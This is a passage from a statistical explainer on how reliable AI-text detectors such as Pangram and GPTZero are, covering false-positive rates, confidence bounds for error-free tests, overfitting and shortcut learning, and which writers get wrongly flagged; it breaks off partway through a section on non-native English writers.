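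For their own test, Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length for every passage. They tested four detectors: Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and an open-source detector that OpenAI had made by training RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognise GPT-2's output. The table gives the share of machine passages that each detector missed, from the easiest of the four models to detect to the hardest.

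| Detector | Missed at a cap of 0.5% | Missed at a cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

Pangram met the stricter cap on false positives with almost no increase in missed AI text. With that cap, Originality.ai missed 0.8% of Gemini's passages and 23% of Claude Opus 4's.

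GPTZero's 100% miss rate makes it look worse than it was. Its FPR was 0.71% at every threshold that Jabarian and Imas tried from 0.1 to 0.9, probably because its scores cluster at the two ends of the scale. That is about a fifth of a percentage point above the 0.5% cap, but the only threshold that met the cap flagged nothing. In theory, GPTZero could have met the cap by flagging a random 70% of its top-scoring texts, and it would still have caught about 70% of machine passages, though nobody would want to choose which students to accuse at random.

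A 0.5% cap on false positives allows Pangram about ten among the 1,992 human passages. With its threshold at 0.5, Pangram had no false positives but missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of machine passages. Depending on the model, that was 24 to 47 more missed passages out of 1,992 than under the cap.

Jabarian and Imas also tried thresholds that maximise sensitivity minus FPR, a common choice called Youden's criterion. It gives a percentage point of false positives the same weight as a percentage point of missed AI text, so it is a poor choice for anyone mainly worried about false accusations. For restaurant reviews, it set Pangram's threshold at 0.002, which gave an FPR of 0.75%.

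Jabarian and Imas set the caps on the same human passages that they used to measure the FPR, so a detector might exceed its cap on new writing. They also tried a cap of 0.01%, but 1,992 passages are too few to test it, since a single false positive makes the rate 0.05%. The miss rate also depends on whether someone tries to avoid detection. After a "humanizer" called StealthGPT had rewritten the machine passages, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the model and genre, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

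### When a new model comes out

Jabarian and Imas expected their results to go out of date and called for regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators run on banks. Nakajima and Mizuno's October 2026 study provides a good reason for such audits. They took 4,000 abstracts published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. They then had 23 models, released by OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba between June 2023 and August 2026, reduce each abstract to bullet points and write it up again.

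They sent Pangram 3.3.2 a sample of 400 rewrites from each model and 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram flagged one of the 5,000, an FPR of 0.02%. But it labelled many of the rewrites "fully human-written":

| Field | Rewrites missed |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | 26.5% |
| Physical sciences | 31.4% |
| Life sciences | 33.4% |
| Health sciences | 45.2% |

The differences between models were even larger. Pangram missed 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026.

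These rates are far higher than the 3% of fully machine-written texts that Pangram 4.1 missed in the tests by Desai and colleagues. Version 4.1 is newer than version 3.3.2, which Pangram retired at the end of September 2026. Rewritten abstracts are also harder to detect because they keep much of the original's content and terminology.

Nakajima and Mizuno used Pangram's own verdicts, so it isn't clear how many of the misses a lower threshold would have prevented. Lowering the threshold on detectors they trained themselves did little to help catch text from an unfamiliar model. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites at an FPR of 1%, and 14% at an FPR of 5%. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's own rewrites caught 97.4% at an FPR of 1%.

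Most new models were much easier to detect. Of the 20 models with predecessors from the same company, 18 were similar enough to those predecessors that a detector trained only on the older models caught at least 85% of the rewrites. The exceptions were Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, whose vocabulary differed most from that of earlier models.

*Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) found that in March 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.4, Pangram 3.2 classified 66% of the model's abstracts as fully human. It misclassified none of the 100 human-written abstracts. By May, after an update, Pangram caught significantly more of the GPT-5.4 abstracts.

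An institution might try to cover every model by running several detectors and flagging any text that at least one of them flags. Nakajima and Mizuno tried this with 23 detectors, one for each model, each with an FPR of about 1%. Together, they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been about 21%. The combination missed only 1.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, but when the researchers recalibrated it to a combined FPR of 1.1%, it missed 16.4%. A single detector trained on a mixture of rewrites from all 23 models had an FPR of 0.8% and missed 33.8%.

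The same problem affects a teacher who runs an essay through several commercial detectors and acts on any flag. The combined false positive rate is at least as high as that of the worst detector, and usually higher.

### How makers favour one error over the other

Detector makers generally treat a false positive as worse than a miss, and they can build that preference into training. A neural network learns by adjusting itself to reduce its "loss", a number that measures how wrong its answers are. If the network gives a text a probability p of being machine-written, the usual loss is −log(p) when the text is machine-written and −log(1 − p) when it is human-written. To penalise false positives more heavily, the maker multiplies the loss on human texts by a weight w.

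Suppose that, among training texts with certain features, a share q are machine-written. The network's average loss on those texts is lowest when

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

If w is 1, p equals q. If w is 10 and half of the texts are machine-written, p is 1/11, or about 9%. With w still at 10 and a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the texts only if more than 10/11 of them, or about 91%, are machine-written.

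For a network that learned perfectly, this weight would have the same effect as a higher threshold. Every score between 0 and 1 would fall, but the scores would stay in the same order, so the ROC curve wouldn't change. Real networks don't learn perfectly, so the weight can also affect which distinctions they learn. Hard-negative mining, which retrains the network on its own false positives, is more clearly meant to raise the curve.

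Pangram uses both methods. Emi doesn't give the weight, but says the company chooses its threshold using millions of documents. Emi, Thai and colleagues (2026) describe a further calibration of the network's outputs after training, also to avoid false positives, in *Pangram 3.1*, the model card for a January 2026 version. They say the weighting and calibration make a false positive five times less likely than a false negative.

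That ratio varies with the kind of text. On texts from RAID, version 3.1 had an FPR of 0.05% and an FNR of 0.69%, about 14 times as high. On English academic writing, the FPR was higher than the FNR, at 0.03% versus 0.00%.

When it released version 3.3 in May 2026, Pangram promised never to reduce its overall FNR by flagging more human texts. The promise still allows it to lower its FPR by missing more AI texts. On the RAID sample reported by Masrour and colleagues, version 3.3 had an FPR of 0.01%, lower than version 3.1's, but its FNR was higher, at 0.93%. A stricter threshold alone would produce that pattern, but it wouldn't explain why the FNR fell from 2.8% to 1.5% on a random sample of chatbot answers.

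Pangram 4, released in July 2026, was a clearer improvement. It made one-fourteenth as many false positives as its predecessor and missed one-sixth as many machine texts, according to company figures in The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. Its false positive rate was 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000 human texts, and it detected 99.66% of machine texts.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study by outside researchers, also found Pangram 4 much better than an open-source detector at avoiding both false positives and misses. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages that the study treated as human-written, while the open-source detector flagged 1,593. On a separate set of non-English machine-written texts, Pangram 4 caught 70.8% and the open-source detector caught 36.3%, so Pangram 4 still missed almost three in ten.

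The improvement made detection more expensive. Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor, and the price for developers rose two- to tenfold, to $0.05 per 100 words. Desai and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, checking 1,000 documents from their collection with Pangram 4.1 costs $376. Checking them with OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol, which was about as accurate on prose, costs $27.

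## What does a test with no false positives prove?

A test with no false positives shows that a detector's FPR is probably low, but no test can show that it is zero. Suppose a detector flags 1 in every 500 human texts. If a tester gives it 495 human texts, there is a 37% chance that it flags none, which is the same result that a detector with an FPR of 1 in 10,000 would usually get.

Surgeons have the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, complained that surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of keyhole operations. They reminded their colleagues of a simple formula, published by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983, for the highest risk consistent with such a record. The formula applies equally to a detector that produces no false positives in a test.

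### The rule of three

Let p be a detector's true FPR on some kind of writing. The chance that it doesn't flag a particular human text is 1 − p. If a test has n independent texts, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which gets smaller as p gets larger. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have made the perfect score less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't reject is the one for which

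(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

so the upper 95% confidence bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives np ≈ 2.996, and the bound is about 3/n. This shortcut is called the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes it as very accurate for large n. It is usable even for small samples. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the share of pages with a typo at 15%, and the exact bound is 13.9%.

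The bound is the highest FPR that the test leaves plausible, not an estimate of the true FPR. The "95%" describes the method, which gives a bound below the true FPR at most 5% of the time, whatever that FPR is. Someone who already has good evidence that a detector is accurate can reasonably believe that its FPR is far below the bound.

The table applies the formula to five perfect scores.

| Human texts | Detector | Flagged | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
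|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 essays by non-native English speakers | Pangram 3.3 | 0 | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 278 student reading responses | Pangram | 0 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 495 passages by published authors | Pangram 3.3.2 and GPTZero | 0 each | 0.60% | 0.61% |
| 1,058 speeches | Pangram 3.3 | 0 | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 9,989 film scripts | Pangram 3.3 | 0 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The essays, speeches and scripts are from the model card by Masrour and colleagues, and the 495 passages are from Epoch AI. The reading responses are from *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* (Reagle, 2026). Reagle had kept seven years of students' coursework, and Pangram rated all 278 sampled responses from before ChatGPT's launch as human-written.

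A detector that never flags anything would also have passed that test, but Pangram did flag later responses from the same course, rating 42% of the fall 2025 sample as AI or "Mixed". Reagle checked only about 50 responses per term because even that cost around $30 in total. Finding no false positives in all 1,422 surviving responses from the terms up to the end of 2022 would have lowered the upper bound on the false positive rate from 1.1% to 0.2%.

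A tester who found errors can still publish a rate of "0.00%". Any rate below 0.005% rounds to 0.00% at two decimal places, so a single error won't show in a sample of more than 20,000 texts. The sets of speeches and film scripts are too small for this to happen. But Pangram 3.3's model card also gives an FNR of 0.00% on 48,443 machine-written academic texts, and the detector could have missed one or two of them.

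A perfect score also applies only to the version of the detector that was tested. On 11,652 pages of documentation for Amazon's cloud services, Emi and colleagues reported an FPR of 0.00% for Pangram 3.1 and 0.01%, or one page, for version 3.3. Two versions with the same true FPR could easily differ by one page, so this doesn't show that the newer version is worse.

### Epoch AI's test of three detectors

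Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on the same human-written passages and measured how much machine text each missed. The human passages came from 99 well-known authors: 33 bloggers, 33 fiction writers and 33 scientists. Each author contributed five passages of about 500 words.

Three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) then wrote two passages for each author. For one, the model read five of the author's real passages and wrote a new one in the same style. For the other, it wrote on the same topic from a basic prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". That gave 297 style imitations and 297 ordinary machine passages.

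| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Ordinary machine passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were fiction. It also missed the most imitations, so its extra false positives weren't simply a tradeoff for catching more machine text. All three detectors missed imitations of scientists most often. Pangram missed 25 of 99, including 16 of the 33 by Gemini, but only 1 of 99 imitations of fiction writers.

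The 0.6% bound for Pangram and GPTZero assumes that the 495 human passages are independent. Epoch AI acknowledges that they are not fully independent, because each author wrote five of them. An author's habits appear in all five, so after a detector judges one correctly, the other four add less information than four passages by new authors would.

A standard formula for this kind of sample gives its effective size:

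effective size = 495 / (1 + 4ρ)

Here 4 is the number of other passages by the same author, and ρ is the correlation between a detector's errors on two passages by one author. If ρ is 0, the passages are independent and the bound stays at 0.6%. If ρ is 0.5, the sample is equivalent to 165 independent passages and the bound rises to 1.8%. If ρ is 1, the detector always flags or clears an author's passages together, so the sample is equivalent to 99 independent passages and the bound is 3.0%.

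A perfect score gives no information about ρ, because there are no errors to correlate. Originality.ai's errors could provide some, because its 16 false positives in fiction may have come from 16 different authors or from as few as four. Reagle's sample has the same weakness, since students wrote more than one response each.

When someone accuses an individual, the number of authors tested can matter more than the number of passages. Epoch AI's results are consistent with up to 3% of similar authors having a style that Pangram or GPTZero would flag every time. Pangram's much larger tests suggest the true share is far smaller. Neither bound necessarily holds for students, whose writing may differ from that of successful authors.

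### One false positive in 24,000

The company's *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) also gives Pangram 4's FPR as one in 24,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 72,000 human texts with no false positives to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 24,000. With one false positive, the tester would need about 114,000 texts, and with ten, about 407,000.

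Pangram ran a larger test. According to eesel AI's copy of the figures in the model card, Pangram 4 flagged 41 of 1,000,000 English texts from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. If the texts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 0.0029% to 0.0056%, or about one in 34,000 to one in 18,000. (*Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026) gives 0.0032% to 0.0050%, which is too narrow for 41 errors.) The observed rate, about one in 24,000, is therefore a good estimate for web pages like these, but it isn't an upper bound.

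The company also tested 996,273 human texts in 104 languages and found 14 false positives, a rate of 0.0014%. Most languages had none, and Ukrainian had the highest rate, at 0.036%. The samples averaged about 9,600 texts per language, and finding no false positives in a sample that size is still consistent with a true false positive rate of 0.03%. A language with no recorded errors may therefore not be much safer than Ukrainian.

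Emi once criticised a rival, Copyleaks, for publishing a "naked number", an FPR of 0.2% with no information about the texts behind it. Pangram 4's figure is better documented, and with a million texts, chance matters less than whether the texts a user wants to check resemble the web pages in the test. Pangram warns that its detector may be less reliable on templated writing, technical manuals and text full of mathematical notation, and the detector doesn't accept texts under 50 words.

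An average over web pages can also hide a high false-positive rate in an uncommon kind of writing. Version 3.3 flagged 0.49% of 12,769 human poems. If Pangram 4 did no better on poems, and one web page in 1,000 was a poem, poems would account for only about 5 of the 41 false positives. Yet a human poem would be 120 times as likely to be flagged as the average page. Testing another million web pages would make the average more precise, but it would not reveal the higher rate for poems.

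When Kharisma wrote the review in August 2026, nobody outside the company had tested Pangram 4. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports 2 false positives in 20,100 web pages. That result is consistent with the company's figure of one in 24,000, because a detector with that false positive rate would make at least two errors in a sample of that size about 20% of the time. But it is also consistent with rates of up to 0.03%, so it can't confirm the company's claim.

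### Pangram 4.1 and the frontier models

The study by Desai and colleagues provides similar evidence for Pangram 4.1 and for general-purpose language models available in November 2026. The table shows how many of the 9,687 human-written English texts each system flagged as AI prose.

| Detector | Flagged | FPR | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 0 | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 0.01% | 0.05% |
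| Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 0.03% | 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 0.10% | 0.18% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 208 | 2.15% | 2.4% |

These are excellent results for most of the models, which were not built as detectors. The researchers caution that errors this rare can't establish a ranking, and the difference between Pangram's zero errors and Gemini 4 Carbon's one could easily be luck. The difference between Pangram's zero and Claude Opus 5.5's ten is probably not luck. If the two were equally likely to make each error, Claude would make all ten only about one time in 1,000.

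Pangram 4.1's perfect score is still consistent with an FPR as high as about one in 3,200. A detector that flagged one human text in 24,000 would have a 67% chance of flagging none of the 9,687 tested, so the result fits the company's claim for version 4 but is a weak test of it. The result also can't simply be added to the earlier ones, because some texts would be counted twice. The study's 24 datasets include nearly all of Epoch AI's human passages and 663 of those collected by Jabarian and Imas.

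The result also depends on which texts are tested. Desai and colleagues started with 11,689 documents labelled as fully human and removed 2,002 before calculating the false positive rates. They took out all the non-English texts, because some might have been machine-translated, and contaminated web pages, such as pages from before 2022 with AI-written summaries attached. On the full set, Pangram 4.1 classified 99.9% of the documents correctly, which means it flagged between 6 and 17 of the removed documents.

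Some of those flags may have been correct. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint ran a test on scanned books and traced every flag to text that the scanning software had invented. Removing doubtful documents keeps correct flags from counting as errors, but it can also remove real false positives, especially if many of them are in languages other than English.

Desai and colleagues also tested the models on news articles published after the models' release. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 articles that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human, about 50 times its false positive rate on the main set. Nobody has verified who wrote those articles, so the roughly four that Gemini flagged could be false positives or machine-written articles that Pangram missed.

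## When does a perfect test score come from overfitting?

A detector overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training or test data that do not hold for new texts. It can then get a perfect score on a test and still flag many human-written texts from users as AI-written. A larger test doesn't reveal the problem if all its texts share those peculiarities.

Developers usually guard against overfitting with a held-out test set of labelled texts kept out of training. A perfect score on it can still mislead in four ways. The detector may have memorised the test texts anyway, or it may rely on a shortcut that works only in that dataset. The developer may have tuned the detector against the same test many times. Or the test may cover only one narrow kind of writing, which is a fault in the test rather than overfitting but has the same effect on users.

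### Memorised texts

A detector memorises a text when it learns that text's label instead of the general features of machine writing. A detector trained on the Gettysburg Address with the label "human", for example, might clear the speech only because it memorised that label. When test texts leak into the training data, researchers call it "contamination".

In the worst case, as veryfineprint points out, a detector could label every pre-ChatGPT text it has memorized as human and everything else as AI. It would have no false positives and no misses on a test of famous old human texts and new machine texts, but it would also flag every new essay a student writes.

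Public benchmarks carry the highest risk of contamination. In Pangram 3.3's model card, Masrour and colleagues warn that benchmarks "can be trivially trained on" once they are public. They also report 100% accuracy on two of them, one with 91 texts and one with 300. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a "zero false positive rate" for both Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from the RAID benchmark. RAID had been public for about two years by then, and its human texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and news sites, so either company could have trained on some of them. There is no evidence that either did, but the test can't rule it out.

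Outsiders often have to take a company's word for what it trained on. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) describes a test by the blogger Cremieux in which Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024. Cremieux asked Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, whether the company had trained on the magazine, and Spero said it had not.

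### The scanned-book test

A better test for memorisation uses texts that a detector is very unlikely to have seen. The blogger veryfineprint, who runs a community for readers of romance novels, bought old books that had no e-book on Amazon and no copy on the Internet Archive, scanned the pages and converted the images to text with software from the AI company Mistral. The 45 books contained 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments averaging 359 words.

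Pangram labelled three of the segments "AI-assisted", one "AI", and the rest human. veryfineprint traced all four AI labels to the text-recognition software, which is itself an AI system and had invented tables on blank pages. In *Double Duty Nurse*, for example, it had filled a blank page with a table in Chinese. Pangram had therefore detected real machine output and had no false positives on the books themselves.

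If Pangram cleared old books only because it had memorised them, it should have flagged a large share of these 45 books. It flagged none, which is strong evidence against wholesale memorisation. The test is much weaker evidence about Pangram's exact false positive rate, partly because 45 books are a small sample of authors.

It also leaves other kinds of overfitting untested. All the books are old, so a detector that treated dated vocabulary as the sign of a human author would label them all human without having memorised any. Such a detector might do much worse on an essay from 2026. Lelong reports in the Belgian newspaper *De Morgen* that Pangram's human training texts all date from before ChatGPT's launch. Thomas Winters, a visiting professor of AI at KU Leuven, told the newspaper that human language has changed since then, and that constructions such as "not X, but Y" have become more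 common.

The scanning could also have made the task easier if it left small recognition errors that a chatbot would be unlikely to make. The sample contains no student essays or business reports.

### Did Pangram flag 44% of *Moby-Dick*?

Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, reports running Herman Melville's 1851 novel through Pangram for a client project on AI detection. Pangram labeled 44% of the novel as AI, which seems to contradict the scanned-book test.

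The novel's 44% score was Brinsa's calculation, not Pangram's. Pangram wouldn't accept the whole book at once, so Brinsa divided the text into blocks, tested them separately and added up the results. Brinsa acknowledges that the figure depends on the size of the blocks, where they begin and end, and how the results are combined. For example, if a tester counted a whole block as AI whenever Pangram flagged any part of it, a few flagged passages in large blocks could produce a figure of 44%.

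The origin of the number is also unclear. Lelong gives the same 44% but attributes it to Sam Illingworth, a British professor who ran only the first pages of *Moby-Dick* through a detector the article calls "Research". The match could be a coincidence, or both accounts could come from one test that somebody described wrongly.

The 44% figure is hard to reconcile with other evidence about Pangram. *Moby-Dick* has about 210,000 words, so with segments as long as those in the scanned-book test, 44% would mean more than 250 false positives. veryfineprint found none in almost 14 times as many words. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) also lists books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, among the sources of Pangram's training data. Pangram may have trained on *Moby-Dick* itself, and as Brinsa says, that should make it better at recognising Melville as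 human.

On its own, the 44% figure is weak evidence of a high false positive rate and no evidence of memorisation. The result could still be correct. The novel is free online, so anyone can repeat the test and record the edition, the block sizes and the version of Pangram.

Brinsa's other example is more relevant to memorisation. Pangram gave a score of 100% AI to a new, unpublished passage that Brinsa had written, using only Grammarly to correct typos and punctuation. A detector that had merely memorised old texts would make this error, but a detector that makes occasional false positives for other reasons might make it too, and one passage isn't enough to tell which kind Pangram is.

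### Private writing

Larger collections of private writing provide better evidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Admissions essays are normally private, so a detector is unlikely to have trained on these.

The researchers used GPTZero, which could in principle memorise texts just as Pangram could. According to Brinsa, the company says it switched from relying on perplexity and burstiness to using a neural network in autumn 2023. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, GPTZero flagged virtually no essays as AI-written. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The essay questions stayed largely the same, so a change of subject doesn't explain the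 rise.

Isley and colleagues counted only the "AI written" verdicts that GPTZero gave with high confidence, so the near-zero rate doesn't apply to its lower-confidence flags. They obtained similar main results with looser criteria and with Pangram.

Whitcomb tested Pangram on two science fiction novels of about 35,000 words each, which Whitcomb had written years before ChatGPT and never released. Pangram flagged nothing in either novel, or in about 10,000 words of unpublished blog posts that Whitcomb had recently written without AI. All of this writing comes from one author, so we can't tell from it how Pangram treats other styles. But the blog posts are a small test on recent human writing, which the scanned books did not include.

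### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates human from machine texts in one dataset but has nothing to do with who wrote them. If all the human essays in a dataset came from PDF files and all the machine essays came straight from a chatbot, a detector could get a perfect score by looking for stray page numbers.

After first adding Wikipedia articles to the training data, Pangram's developers found that one of their early models had learned a shortcut. Emi says the model did very well on held-out articles but very poorly on Wikipedia articles the company had collected by hand.

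The cause was how the dataset formatted pronunciations. Wikipedia often gives the pronunciation of a name in the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for speech sounds. Pangram was using a ready-made dataset from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, in which the human articles had these pronunciations in a strange format. The model learned to classify articles as human or AI from the format of the name alone.

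The held-out articles came from the same dataset and had the same strange formatting, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. The hand-collected articles didn't have that formatting, so the shortcut stopped working. Emi doesn't say which errors the model made on them, but they were presumably false positives, since the model associated the formatting with human writing. Holding out ten times as many articles from the original dataset would only have made a misleading score look more certain.

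Pangram's synthetic mirrors, which match each human text in topic and length, are meant to remove this kind of clue. They didn't help here because the formatting still differed. The second test set, which came from a different source, exposed the shortcut.

The model card by Masrour and colleagues distinguishes between held-out texts from the training datasets and texts from sources that the company kept out of training entirely. But its table of false-positive rates doesn't show which kind each row used, so a reader can't tell whether the perfect score on 9,989 film scripts, for example, came from a source that the detector had trained on.

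Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, examined shortcuts more systematically. They built their own detectors from 30 measurable features of a text, such as punctuation and number of paragraphs, so they could calculate how much each feature contributed to a verdict. They trained four types of classifier on each of two public benchmarks, PAN CLEF and COLING, and tested each trained classifier on both.

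The main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged texts that are machine-written. A perfect detector scores 100. The last row of the table gives the score of a useless detector that flags everything, calculated from the mix of human and machine texts in each test.

| Trained on | F1 on PAN CLEF | F1 on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| PAN CLEF | 95 to 97 | 67 to 77 |
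| COLING | 78 to 83 | 76 to 80 |
| Nothing (flags every text) | about 78 | about 77 |

The detectors trained on PAN CLEF did very well on that benchmark's own texts, and the best would have come second on its leaderboard. On COLING, they did no better than flagging every text as AI-written.

Part of the reason is that COLING was harder for detectors of this kind. Even the detectors trained on COLING barely beat the useless detector on it. In a sample of 10,000 COLING texts, the best of them flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts, an FPR of 74%. But these detectors also did badly on PAN CLEF, and difficulty can't explain that, because detectors of the same design could handle PAN CLEF well. The detectors trained on COLING did badly there because much of what they had learned applied only to COLING.

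One of their shortcuts was the number of paragraphs. Among the texts the COLING detector classified correctly, the machine-written ones had a median of one paragraph and the human ones 17. The human texts it wrongly flagged also had a median of one. A detector like this might classify an essay differently if someone pasted it in without the line breaks.

Pudasaini and colleagues didn't test any commercial detectors. The detectors they tested were much simpler, with FPRs of 6% to 11% even on the benchmark where they did best, so the study doesn't show that Pangram or GPTZero uses similar shortcuts. Combining classifiers can also reduce the problem. On a third benchmark, Ghostbuster, the best single classifier trained on PAN CLEF had an average F1 score of 64, but a combination of all four scored 95.

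### Repeated use of the same test

A perfect score also means less if the developer used the same test to choose between versions of the detector. Suppose a company trains ten versions, each of which flags one human text in 1,000 on average, and runs them all on the same 1,000 human texts. Each version has a 37% chance of flagging none. If their errors are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. The company can release that version and truthfully report no false positives in the test, but its real FPR is still one in 1,000.

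Pangram reuses its test sets each time it prepares a new model. Emi says the model's false-positive rate should not get worse on any of them. The largest sets have up to ten million documents. The smallest, called "challenge sets", have between 10 and 100 and include false positives that people have reported to the company.

This is a sensible way to stop old errors from returning, and reusing a very large test does little harm. If ten equally good detectors each had an FPR of one in 24,000, and the company tested them on a million human texts, the best score among them would typically be about 32 errors, instead of the expected 42. But a perfect score on a challenge set may only show that the developers have fixed the errors they already knew about.

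Pangram also has a list of texts that a new model must classify as human before the company releases it. According to Emi, the list includes the Declaration of Independence, famous lines from literature and Pangram's own website and blog posts. If the model flags any of them, the developers go back to work on it.

Companies have good reason to test their detectors on famous texts before a release, because flagging one is embarrassing. *Proving Humanity* (Gaviola, 2026), an article about the failures of AI detectors, includes an image of ZeroGPT flagging the Book of Genesis. But every version of Pangram that passes this check will classify the Declaration of Independence as human, whether its general FPR is one in 100 or one in a million. A customer who tries the Declaration and gets the right answer therefore learns almost nothing about how well the detector works on student essays.

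### Narrow tests

An uncontaminated test can still cover too little. If Epoch AI had used only ordinary prompts to produce its machine passages, Pangram would have scored perfectly, and nobody would have learned that it missed 10% of the style imitations.

A test whose human writing is all casual can hide false positives in the same way. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) reports that a leading detector flagged careful, formal essays by native English writers more often than some machine text generated at a high "temperature", a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. Depending on the comparison, between 74% and 98% of the commercial AI output in the study was more predictable than the median text by a professional writer. A detector that relies on predictability will therefore tend to mistake the most polished human prose for AI text.

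Such a detector could have a very low false positive rate on forum posts without the test revealing this problem. Pangram and GPTZero seem less prone to it, since neither flagged any of Epoch AI's published authors.

### Overfitting or an easy task?

A perfect score can come from an easy task rather than overfitting. A program that distinguishes English from Chinese, for example, would get one on almost any test. Telling ordinary chatbot prose from ordinary human prose seems easier than many people assume.

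In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour and colleagues trained very simple classifiers on the numbers that Pangram 3.3.2 computes at each stage, or "layer", of processing a text. The classifiers separated human from AI documents with 83% accuracy after the second layer and 100% by layer 24. The researchers expected the early result, because programs that only count words and ignore their order often do reasonably well at detection. The 100% score needs some caution, since it came from about 100 documents from the same sources as Pangram's training data.

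Desai and colleagues found low false-positive rates for most general-purpose models, which is further evidence that the task is easy. The models may have recognised some of the human texts from training, but that is a poor explanation for GPTZero's results on private admissions essays.

A task that is easy for one detector can be hard for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 found no AI or AI-assisted writing on any of the 1,593 web pages that an open-source detector had wrongly flagged, so the open-source detector's errors don't show that those pages were impossible to classify.

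Several checks can help to tell an easy task from overfitting:

- Test the detector on human texts that have never been public. If its FPR is much higher than on similar public texts, it has probably memorised some of the public ones.
- Use texts from a source that the developer did not train on, and change details that have nothing to do with authorship, such as paragraph breaks. If the verdicts change, the detector is probably using a shortcut.
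- Have someone outside the company keep a test set secret and use it only once, on a version that the company has already finished.
- Include many authors and the kinds of writing that users will actually check, along with machine texts that imitate human styles.
- Run a simple word-counting program on the same test. If it also does very well, the texts are easy to separate. The reason could still be a shortcut in the dataset, so the program needs a second test on texts from elsewhere.
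- Include human writing from after 2022, with a record of how each person wrote it. The logged editor that Dycke and colleagues used is one way to collect such texts.

Pangram and GPTZero have done well on writing that was probably not in their training data, so memorisation probably doesn't explain their low false-positive rates. There is less evidence about recent human writing, because archives from before ChatGPT can't provide it and collecting new texts with reliable records of their origin is slow and expensive.

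## Whose writing is wrongly flagged more often than average?

A detector's overall FPR is an average over many writers and kinds of writing, so one author's risk can be far above or below it. Suppose a detector flags 0.01% of the essays that 95% of a university's students write by themselves, and 1% of those by the other 5%. If all students write the same number of essays, the overall FPR is

0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0595%

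The 5% of students at highest risk get 84% of the false positives. Their risk is about 17 times the average, while the risk for other students is about a sixth of the average.

The people wrongly flagged more often than average could be non-native speakers, poets, or people with nothing in common except a style that resembles a chatbot's. In *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*, Requarth quotes Liam Dugan, lead author of the RAID benchmark, who thinks most people may never get a false positive, while others get a disproportionate share "because they just happen to write like AI".

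### Non-native English writers in 2023

The worry about non-native writers comes largely from one study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The study tested seven detectors on 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. For comparison, it used 88 essays by American eighth-graders, who are about 13.

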